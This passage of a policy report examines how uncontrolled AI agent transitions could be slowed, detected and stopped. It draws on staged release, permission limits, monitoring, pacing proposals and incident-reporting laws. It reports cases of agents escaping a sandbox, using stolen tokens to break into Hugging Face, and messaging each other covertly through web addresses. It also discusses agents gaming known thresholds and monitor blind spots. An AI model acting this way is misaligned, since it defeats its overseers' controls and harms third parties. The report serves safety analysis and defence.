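The Frontier Risk Report also covers models that newer ones have since overtaken. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The limits that METR found in February and March are therefore not a reliable guide to the limits of agents in December.

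### Chips, power and money

Sceptics argue that large AI models could not stay hidden, because they need expensive chips, a lot of electricity and somebody to pay for both. How far this is true depends mostly on the model's size. To run at a useful speed, a model normally needs its weights in fast memory. Developers often store each weight in two bytes but can compress it to half a byte, with some loss of quality.

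The table applies this arithmetic to two models from the Palisade copying experiments and to Kimi K2, a much larger open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at half a byte each | Hardware that could hold the compressed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 14 GB | One 24 GB gaming graphics card |
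| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB | One 80 GB data-centre processor |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Eight 80 GB data-centre processors |

These figures cover only the weights, and a long task needs more memory on top.

The objection is strong for models the size of Kimi K2. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors can draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly eight times as much as an average American home. Few people own such a machine, and those who do are likely to notice if it slows down. The most capable closed models are even harder to run elsewhere, because an agent would first have to steal the weights. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to their models' weights.

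Money is also a constraint, because agents have not shown that they can reliably earn even the rent for the computers a mid-sized model needs. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it earned nothing in any of four runs. Four days is a short time to start a business, but a copy with no savings would have to pay rent almost immediately. A copy on a hijacked machine would pay no rent but would have to keep the owner from noticing it.

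The objection is much weaker for a model that fits on one graphics card, because a gaming computer uses a few hundred watts and millions of people own one. It is also weak inside a large data centre, where a job on eight processors out of 100,000 takes up less than 0.01% of the capacity. The owner might find the job in the billing records, but only by checking them against a list of approved jobs.

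An agent can also use a model that runs on another machine. Copies of the Toronto worm on weak devices used one on a stronger machine, and a copy could similarly use a commercial AI service through a stolen account. Closing that account would disable every copy that relied on it.

Scarce hardware limits how many copies of a model can act at one time, but not how long its files last, because a model that is not running needs no chips or power. The full weights of Qwen3.6-27B would fit on a cheap memory stick, and a person or another agent could restart the model months later.

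For now, hardware requirements make it difficult for a large population of the most capable models to keep running unnoticed outside data centres. They are a much smaller obstacle to a few mid-sized copies, and future copies of that size will be more capable if small models keep improving.

### Irreversibility and dependence

People may fail to remove a system because they have no method that works, or because they have one but are unwilling to accept the losses it would cause. Both situations can look like an AI system that nobody can turn off, but they call for different preparations.

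Zebra mussels are an example of technical irreversibility. Ships brought them to North America's Great Lakes in the 1980s, and by 1990 they had reached all five. They clog water pipes, and almost nobody wants to keep them. In 2006, Virginia's wildlife agency eradicated them from a flooded quarry by pumping in potassium chloride for about three weeks. That worked because the quarry was small and had no connection to other waters. Nobody has a practical way to do the same in the Great Lakes, which also supply drinking water to tens of millions of people.

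GPS, the satellite navigation system, is an example of social dependence. The US government operates it, knows where the satellites are, and has the authority to switch off the civilian signal. But ships and farm machinery use GPS to navigate, and telephone networks use it to keep time. The research institute RTI International estimated in 2019 that an outage would cost the US economy about $1 billion a day. A government that suspected a dangerous fault in GPS would have to be very sure of it before switching the signal off.

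People can reduce their dependence on a system after it is in place, for example by building a second system or keeping older methods in use. They can do much less about technical irreversibility once a system has spread, so most efforts to prevent it have to come earlier. An AI system could present both problems. Firms might rely on an agent for their accounts while unauthorised copies of it run on machines nobody has found. Shutting down the official service would then hurt the firms without stopping the copies.

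Almost no one depended on the internal model in the July incident. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it, so OpenAI could lock it away and give up only some research. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, but OpenAI kept selling it. OpenAI had good reason to treat the two differently, because the internal model powered nearly all of the agents involved and customers use GPT-5.6 Sol with stronger safeguards. But if the evidence had pointed mainly to GPT-5.6 Sol, withdrawing it would have interrupted the work of everyone who relied on it, including METR's investigators, who were using it to read the records of the attack.

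## Safeguards that slow the transition

An AI system that a hundred people use is much easier to withdraw than one that runs on millions of machines. Developers and regulators can therefore replace one large step with several small ones. They can release a system to a few users first, limit its tools and permissions, test it in isolation before connecting it to anything, or slow the development of the next system. These measures work only if somebody checks the results of each step before allowing the next.

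### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then millions of devices had crashed (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*). Microsoft estimated the total at about 8.5 million, which was under 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike*).

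Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* explains that IT staff had to go to the machines in person. Nearly 11 days passed before CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running its software were back online.

CrowdStrike had tested the software. Its program on each computer compares the computer's activity with a set of rules that the company updates often. In February 2024, the company introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the 21st field accepted anything in all the tests and in the first few rules sent to customers, so the program never looked for the missing value. One of the rules sent on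 19 July did use the field, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike now tries each new rule on a small group of computers, then sends it to larger and larger groups, called rings. It waits after each step to collect data, and can reverse the update if something goes wrong. Customers can now also choose when and where they receive updates.

If the July update had gone to 1% of those computers first, with a two-hour wait before the next group, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. That assumes CrowdStrike would have noticed the problem just as quickly, which seems likely because crashes are easy to notice.

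Staged release works less well for rare or slow faults. If a fault crashes one computer in 10,000, a first ring of 1,000 computers has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. The ring would need about 30,000 computers for a 95% chance. A two-hour wait won't reveal a fault that takes a month to do harm, however large the ring is. Waiting also leaves customers exposed for longer, because CrowdStrike sends these rules to protect them from new attacks. If attacks double daily, making the last ring wait a day doubles the number of attacks on its computers.

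### Staged release for agents, robots and vehicles

A company that runs an AI agent on its own servers can withdraw it faster than CrowdStrike withdrew its update, and nobody has to visit users' computers. But the company can't take back emails the agent has sent or files other people have downloaded. It also has to look harder for problems, since an agent that gives customers wrong information may seem to be working normally.

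The first ring also limits who uses the agent, but the agent can still affect people outside it. An agent with 100 users may write to 10,000 people who never agreed to take part in a trial. A developer could reduce this problem by limiting how many outsiders each agent can contact in the early stages.

Some problems appear only when many agents run at once. Only a small share of the agents in OpenAI's July test used the message board, so a trial with ten agents might have shown nothing unusual. Developers therefore need to gradually increase both the number of customers and the number of agents running together, and look for contact between agents after each increase.

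Robots and vehicles are more like the crashed Windows computers, because the manufacturer can send a fix wirelessly only to a machine that still starts and connects. Many Android phones keep the previous version of their software and return to it if an update fails to start. The same precaution makes sense for a delivery robot.

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless taxis, and a faulty update makes them stop in the road. If 20 crews can each remove one taxi an hour, clearing them all will take 50 hours, and the stopped taxis may block the crews. If only 5% of the taxis had received the update, the crews would finish in two and a half hours. The first group to receive an update should also cover a variety of conditions, because a fault that appears only in snow will not show up in a warm, dry city.

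Stages can also fail when a company bases the timing of the next one on cost, as partly happened with Dots. A better trigger would be a test that the company describes in advance, with a named person outside the product team who can refuse to continue.

### Limits on context, tools and permissions

A developer who wants to limit an agent by its abilities has to know which abilities are dangerous. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the research group Apollo Research, argue that nobody knows this well enough yet. Researchers disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control, what smaller skills make them up, and how strong each would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore propose limiting three things that people can control directly:

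- The *deployment context* is the combination of what the system is for and where it works. Translating old documents for an army is much less risky than choosing targets for the same army.
- *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities that let the system affect the world, such as an email account or internet access.
- *Permissions* are what it may do with them. For example, an agent might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read it.

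Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the affordances and permissions its task requires. They urge particular care in critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research, where a fault could have severe effects and spread before people can react. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. The deployer makes these decisions and should review them at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

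Their example is an agent that manages somebody's email. Its owner plans to let it use the internet, see the calendar, open files, and read, send and delete messages. But the agent can answer emails without the internet and archive messages instead of deleting them. It needs to know when its owner is free, but not that the owner has a medical appointment. If it has to attach files, the owner can put suitable ones in a separate folder.

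A small firm could introduce such an agent in stages:

| Stage | What the agent can do | What must happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Test mailbox | Answer invented emails on an isolated computer | Testers find no serious errors, even when emails contain misleading instructions |
| Drafts | Read the current conversation and write replies, which staff check and send | Staff check 3,000 drafts and find no serious errors |
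| Colleagues | Send up to 50 emails a day inside the firm and attach files from one folder | Three months pass without a serious error, and staff manage for a day without the agent |
| Customers | Write to existing customers and see when staff are free | The firm plans no further stage, so the agent never gets open internet access or permission to delete |

The figure is 3,000 because an agent that made a serious error in one draft in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of making none in 3,000. A firm that sees none can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Checking 3,000 drafts takes 30 working days at 100 a day. The standard is still not very demanding, since an agent just below that error rate could make a serious error about every ten days if it sent 100 emails a day.

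The draft stage is probably the most likely to fail, because people who approve 100 good drafts a day soon stop reading them. The firm could occasionally insert a bad draft to see whether anyone catches it. It should also return to the draft stage if the developer replaces the model, since the previous model wrote the 3,000 drafts. Someone who is not under pressure to save time, such as the person responsible for security, should decide when to move to the next stage.

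The software around the agent has to enforce the limits. Telling the agent about them is not enough, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Even enforced limits can be wrong. Stix and colleagues recommend considering every action an affordance could make possible. This is good advice, but it can't be followed completely in an open domain. OpenAI's package service, for example, gave agents far more options than the company had foreseen.

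Stix and colleagues identify two weaknesses that will probably grow with time. Tight limits make an agent less useful, so companies and governments will have reasons to loosen them as agents improve and competitors give theirs more freedom. More capable systems may also persuade people to grant them wider access, or find ways around the limits. An agent that requests one more permission each time it gets stuck could build up broad access if its owner never considers the total.

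### Isolation and testing before access

A developer can test a system for dangerous abilities before giving it any access to the outside world. To find out the most it can do, testers often remove its usual safeguards and give it hard problems. These tests can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use, and they need stronger isolation.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox before its agents escaped from it in July. It reported that the agents combined previously unknown flaws in the package service. A tester's checklist cannot include unknown flaws, but a developer can design its systems so that a single flaw is not enough for an agent to escape.

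A second barrier can add a lot of protection when agents work alone, but much less when they share what they learn. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of getting through a barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. If each agent has to get through two such barriers alone, the chance falls to about 0.02%. But if the first agent to get through the first barrier tells the others how, all 20,000 can attack the second, and the chance that at least one gets through both is about 75%. Preventing agents from communicating may therefore do more good than adding another barrier.

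OpenAI changed its test environments along these lines. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most capable models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the work case by case and restarted what it judged safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new network controls designed so that breaking into one service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. The company also removed potentially vulnerable services that many test environments had shared, and began continuously using its own models to attack the barriers. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

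In October 2026, after reviewing its own incidents, Anthropic said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the most obvious way for a model to get out of a test environment, but it also makes the tests less informative about how a model behaves on the real internet. Anthropic has also brought in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, so its own staff are no longer the only people who can judge whether its tests are adequate.

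Ajeya Cotra of METR says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. She thinks developers also have to change what leads agents to cheat. OpenAI has started to reward models in training for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. If this works, fewer agents will try to escape containment, but OpenAI has not yet shown how well the training works when a task is both important and impossible.

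### Why tests miss some abilities

The CrowdStrike fault got through testing because nothing in the tests used the 21st field. An AI agent can likewise have an ability that no test requires. OpenAI trains some agents to share work through an approved tool. It believes agents without this tool learned from that training to communicate in other ways, such as by leaving messages in web addresses. A test of one agent working alone could not have revealed this, because the agent would have had no other agent to communicate with.

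Abilities that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. Many developers set a threshold for each ability and add safeguards when a model reaches it. Stix and colleagues point out that these thresholds usually don't account for combinations. A model could fall just short of the thresholds for hacking and for managing servers, yet still be able to break into a server and keep a program running there.

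An agent can combine its tools in too many ways to test them all, and the order in which it uses them may matter too. Testers can instead isolate the agent, give it a long task and all the tools it might someday have, and see how it combines them. They will still miss some combinations, but they will learn more than by testing each tool separately. A developer should also repeat the tests when it adds a tool or changes the harness, since either change can give the agent a new use for an ability it already had.

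### Three ways to pace development

Three proposals or actions from the second half of 2026 would also slow the arrival of new models, in different ways.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In their letter, quoted by Reece (2026), they argue that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the debate that followed about when slowing down would be prudent and whether to prepare for it at all. Preparing seems easier to justify than slowing down, because a government that waits until it needs to verify a slowdown will probably not have time to develop a way to do so.

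In August, OpenAI voluntarily paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it improved isolation and monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for its results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August while the company ran smaller ones to check how the models behaved.

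OpenAI decided to slow the release of its Astra model partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, and partly because it had early evidence that Astra might reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models for such a reason.

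Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's pause. She argued that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time. OpenAI decided when to pause, what evidence it needed and when to resume, and several of its senior safety staff had recently left.

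In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting some of these decisions into law. The legislation would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. He suggests, for example, that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

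| | What it limits | What allows the next step | Who decides | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing until governments and companies use it | Progress on risks, security and oversight | Governments and companies, by agreement | They never agree that the time has come |
| OpenAI's pause | One company's training | Better safeguards and evidence about the models' behaviour | OpenAI | Competitors continue, or OpenAI resumes too soon |
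| Amodei's wait | The use of a much stronger model to build the next | 60 to 90 days, with time for testing | Legislators and regulators | Developers avoid the definition of "much stronger", or work moves abroad |

A fixed wait would slow AI development more when progress is fast, so the proposal is better suited to a sudden acceleration than to ordinary progress. If each model takes a year to build, adding 60 days reduces the pace by about 14%. If AI becomes good enough at research to build its successor in a month, the same wait reduces the pace by two thirds. However fast the research goes, a developer that had to wait every time could build at most about six new generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

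"Much stronger" is hard to define. If the law applied only to improvements of 20% or more on some test, a developer could make four improvements of 10% without waiting and end up with a model 46% better. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. Developers could also take fewer but larger steps, which would defeat the purpose, so the law would need to limit the size of each step as well as set a minimum time between steps.

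Requiring developers to wait before using a model to help build its successor might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and a law that delayed only their use in research could still have allowed the test. The proposed rules on risk assessment and outside evaluators would be more relevant to such a case.

### Competition and regulatory capture

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. Anthropic used to promise to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, but removed this commitment in February 2026. The explanation Axios quotes was about what happens when a single developer pauses. This is good evidence that voluntary promises weaken under competition, since Anthropic had presented itself as the cautious company.

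Amodei (2026) argues in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries should slow down together, with government help where competition law makes this difficult. He also wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. Cotra told Axios that the problem will not end without rules that everyone has to follow.

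The objection about foreign competition is strongest if other countries are close behind. AISI found that leading open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity tasks. If competitors worked at the same speed without waiting, an American developer could lose a lead of that size after two or three waits. The lead would probably shrink more slowly than that, because developers who are behind learn from the leaders' methods and products, and would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed down. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get the most powerful AI first.

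Another objection is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes rules to benefit itself. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for the November plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had earlier made a related criticism of the September essay. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

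The objection applies more to some parts of the plan than to others. Audits and risk assessments take up a larger share of a small company's budget, so they could protect established companies unless the law exempts developers whose models are too weak to be dangerous. A waiting period for much stronger models would mostly delay the leading developer, which at the time was Anthropic. Amodei can also point out that Anthropic accepted outside evaluators before any law required it to. But this doesn't make the company a suitable judge of its own models, and the plan would be easier to defend if a public body set the thresholds and decided when a developer had met them.

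The proposal's political prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had responded favourably to the September essay. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans but could move when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The White House might still oppose it.

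### Whether delay stores up a larger jump

Delay can create an overhang of unused capability. Suppose a developer trains a new model every six months, each with twice as much computing power as the last. A government then bans large training runs for two years but lets the developer keep buying chips. When the ban ends, the next model could use 16 times as much computing power as the previous one. The world would have gained two years but lost the three models in between, each of which might have revealed a problem while it was still small.

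This is a serious objection to a long ban that covers only training, but a much weaker one to a short wait. At the same rate of growth, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add only 26% to 41% to the computing power available for the next model. A government could also limit the stock of chips, or require developers to increase the size of their training runs gradually after a pause. OpenAI's decision to do smaller runs before its largest one is an example of such a gradual increase. A long pause might also reduce investment, so developers would buy fewer chips than planned.

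The objection also depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers. He compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He believes current models show enough of it for an extra year or two of research to greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the next jump might be larger but would meet much better safeguards. If researchers need to see the next models to make progress, the pause would achieve less.

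If a developer delays releasing a model but keeps training it, a different overhang builds up between what the model can do and what outsiders can use. The public eventually faces a larger change, and other companies have less time to prepare their defences. Giving outside testers and security teams early access would let them start preparing before the general release.

Limits on tools and permissions can also make the eventual transition more sudden. A firm might allow its email agent only to write drafts for two years while the developer repeatedly improves the model. If somebody then removes the limit, perhaps by mistake, the firm would be exposed to two years of improvements at once. It can reduce the surprise by regularly testing the agent in isolation with more access than it has at work, and by granting new permissions one at a time.

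## Safeguards that detect and stop an unplanned transition

Staged releases and tight permissions limit how much can go wrong at once, but they can fail, as OpenAI's tested sandbox did in July 2026. People then have to notice the problem, understand it, decide to act, stop the activity, warn others and recover. The slowest step matters most because copies of an agent can keep multiplying during that step.

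### Noticing

AI companies increasingly use one model to monitor another. OpenAI now requires monitors that read a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during training or evaluation. For models in the Astra class, the rule also covers all other work with tools. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the company monitored many of its largest reinforcement learning runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that the agents escaped from.

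OpenAI may be too optimistic in estimating that this monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the break-in. The company improved its techniques while studying this incident, and a different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also notes research showing that a model's written reasoning is not always an accurate account of its goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

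Developers publish few error rates for their monitors. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's report of the same name, gives a catch rate of over 80% in artificial scenarios. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents a day and ten of them try something serious. A monitor that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags one harmless agent in 1,000 would produce about 108 alerts a day, of which eight would be real. Checking them all at half an hour each would take 54 hours. The chance of missing all ten bad agents would be about one in ten million if the monitor's mistakes were independent, but 20% if all ten exploited the same blind spot.

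Nobody outside the AI companies can read an agent's reasoning, so outside defenders need other signs. Some agents identify themselves, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which has cryptographically signed its web requests since 2025 so that websites can check where they came from. When agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company spent days not knowing whose they were. Signatures would shorten that delay for agents working through approved channels, but an agent that has escaped a sandbox is unlikely to sign its requests.

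Decoy servers can detect AI agents even when the agents don't cooperate. Reworr and Volkov, in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), put a deliberately weak server online and hid instructions in it that a language model would tend to follow but an ordinary hacking program would not. They also timed the replies, since a model answers faster than a person. Over three months the server recorded more than 8 million attempted attacks, and eight of the visitors looked like AI agents. The count is old, but anyone who repeated the experiment regularly could see how fast such visits were growing.

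A fake password is a simpler decoy. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so any attempt is suspicious. If someone had planted a fake token among the Hugging Face tokens that OpenAI's agents found on 10 July, an agent might have tried it and set off an alarm hours before the break-in early the next morning.

Companies that rent out computers also know who pays for each machine and how much it is used. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Such records help investigators who already know what they are looking for, but they are less useful for raising the first alarm, because a copy of an AI agent on a hijacked machine appears under an innocent customer's name. If the number of copies doubles every day, it could double 30 times before that customer notices the extra usage on a monthly bill.

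### Understanding and deciding

According to Fortune, OpenAI's new procedure says monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation, so up to an hour can pass between detection and a pause. In an hour, a population that doubles daily would grow by about 3%, but one that doubles hourly would grow by 100%.

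Under the new procedure, on-call staff would need a reason to continue a test. On 27 June, they let the test run because they found no reason to stop it that they thought good enough. On 19 July, the decisive alert came at 12:03, so a pause would have been due by 12:33. Instead, agents spent about five hours reading secrets while staff investigated.

The rule could still fail in a case like 27 June. It applies only to the most severe alerts, and someone has to decide which those are. The responders that day might also have called the alert false because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. The rule would be stronger if an alert counted as a false alarm only after someone had confirmed that the agents had permission to do what they were doing.

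OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about which teams must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules address the problem in May and June, when different groups each knew part of what was happening. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. That would remove the half-hour delay and any reluctance to interrupt a colleague's work, but an automated system that acted on all 108 alerts in the earlier example would interrupt 100 harmless agents a day.

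Cutting off one agent's network connection by mistake wastes little, while mistakenly halting a training run on thousands of chips can be very expensive. OpenAI is therefore building a system with different responses for different levels of severity. It would make sense to automate the least expensive responses first.

### Lessons from trading halts

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades. In the United States, if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. The thresholds are public, and nobody has to explain the fall before trading stops.

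The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but the halts did not remove the reasons for selling, and on 16 March the index closed 12% down.

After the Flash Crash of 2010, regulators added five-minute trading pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far from their recent average. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 such pauses in 471 shares and funds. Each pause was reasonable on its own, but together they made it harder for traders to value the funds, many of which held shares that had also stopped trading.

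China had a worse experience with the system it introduced in January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close together that once trading resumed, investors hurried to sell before the market shut. The market closed early on two of the system's first four days, once after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators dropped the system.

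An AI company could copy the best feature of these halts, a trigger that doesn't require anyone to understand what is happening. "Any internet connection from a sandbox that should be offline" would have been a suitable trigger on 26 May, seven weeks before the decisive alert. Agents that know about a threshold might hurry, as the Chinese investors did, or stay just below it, so a company should probably keep some of its triggers out of the training data.

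A halt to AI agents should last until someone has found and fixed the cause. A stock market can reopen after 15 minutes because the pause gives people time to think, but OpenAI's agents did not reconsider during their pause in July, and they were online again within a day of the tests resuming.

Automatic protections can also cause failures. OpenAI has described an outage of about 30 minutes that involved a "protective circuit breaker", which had paused part of the system that assigns computers to models. If hospitals or power companies came to rely on a model, stopping it because of a false alarm could do more harm than the misbehaviour the safeguard was meant to prevent.

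### Stopping

A developer can pause a model running on its own machines within minutes of deciding to. The full response takes longer, and took OpenAI ten days in July. In the meantime, responders can reduce the harm by cutting network access and revoking passwords, then preserving the machines' contents as evidence before rebuilding anything.

The law could make companies prepare for an unplanned transition. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a "kill switch", but after the summer's incidents he asked state agencies how to require one. Their answer, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would require companies to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified, and would let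 the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

Verifying that a company can shut down its model may be more useful than a state power to order the shutdown. A company that has never practised a shutdown may discover only during an emergency that another service depends on the model. A state order would matter most if a company refused to act, but in July OpenAI was willing to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, and no official could have told it sooner what that was.

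### Warning others

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

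OpenAI didn't have to report the attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local quotes a state official who told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold". The definition of a reportable incident, in the text published by Counsel Stack, covers four kinds. Three require actual harm, which can be death, bodily injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of such a catastrophe. Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count.

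KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets that exception as covering OpenAI's test. This is debatable, because ExploitGym is designed to make models attack a particular program, not to deceive OpenAI. But the state would still have needed evidence of increased catastrophic risk, and nobody outside the company had much evidence of any kind at the time.

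New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the deadline for reporting an incident as 72 hours. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote a description in which the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. The final amendments bring the act into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, so the act would probably not have covered the July attack either. Illinois has also passed a reporting law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

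In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines that start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The deadlines are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The July attack looks most like a cybersecurity breach, but the act may not have applied, because it covers models on the European market and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

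The table shows when a report would have been due under each rule if the rule had covered the attack. It gives one deadline counted from the alert on 27 June and another counted from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face.

| Rule | Time allowed | Due, counting from 27 June | Due, counting from 20 July | Growth in that time if copies double daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | 28 June | 21 July | 2-fold |
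| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July | 8-fold |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 2 July | 25 July | 32-fold |
| SB 53, other incidents | 15 days | 12 July | 4 August | 32,768-fold |

The date a reporting deadline starts from matters more than its length. If the count had started on 20 July, none of the rules would have produced a report before OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July. If it had started on 27 June, a 72-hour report would have arrived 11 days before the break-in. But on 27 June nobody at OpenAI had concluded that this was a serious incident, and if the deadline starts only when a company reaches that conclusion, a slower investigation gives it more time to report. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53's 15 days as running from the incident, but the statute counts them from its discovery.

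A report also has to reach someone who can use it. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. However, the reporting provisions, as published by Counsel Stack, include no procedure for warning companies that might be attacked next. The state's first summary for legislators is due in 2027 and will omit names. Hugging Face voluntarily published a warning three days after it shut the agents out. OpenAI was slower to share details. Three days after its announcement, other AI executives were still asking how the attack had happened, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

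SB 53's 15-day reports therefore mainly help governments learn. An emergency warning would need to go out within hours, but it could be very short. Hugging Face could have acted on a message that said only "Our agents may be using stolen Hugging Face tokens", and the full report could have followed weeks later.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. It wants the law to cover behaviour that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would cover the break-in but not the more useful warnings, which were the message board in May and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own package service in June. Newsom's order in September referred more broadly to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". *Trust but Verify*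 (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to carrying out SB 53, also says California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. As of 26 November, with less than six weeks left in office, Newsom was still seeking legislative leaders' agreement for a special session (Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026)).

### Outside investigators

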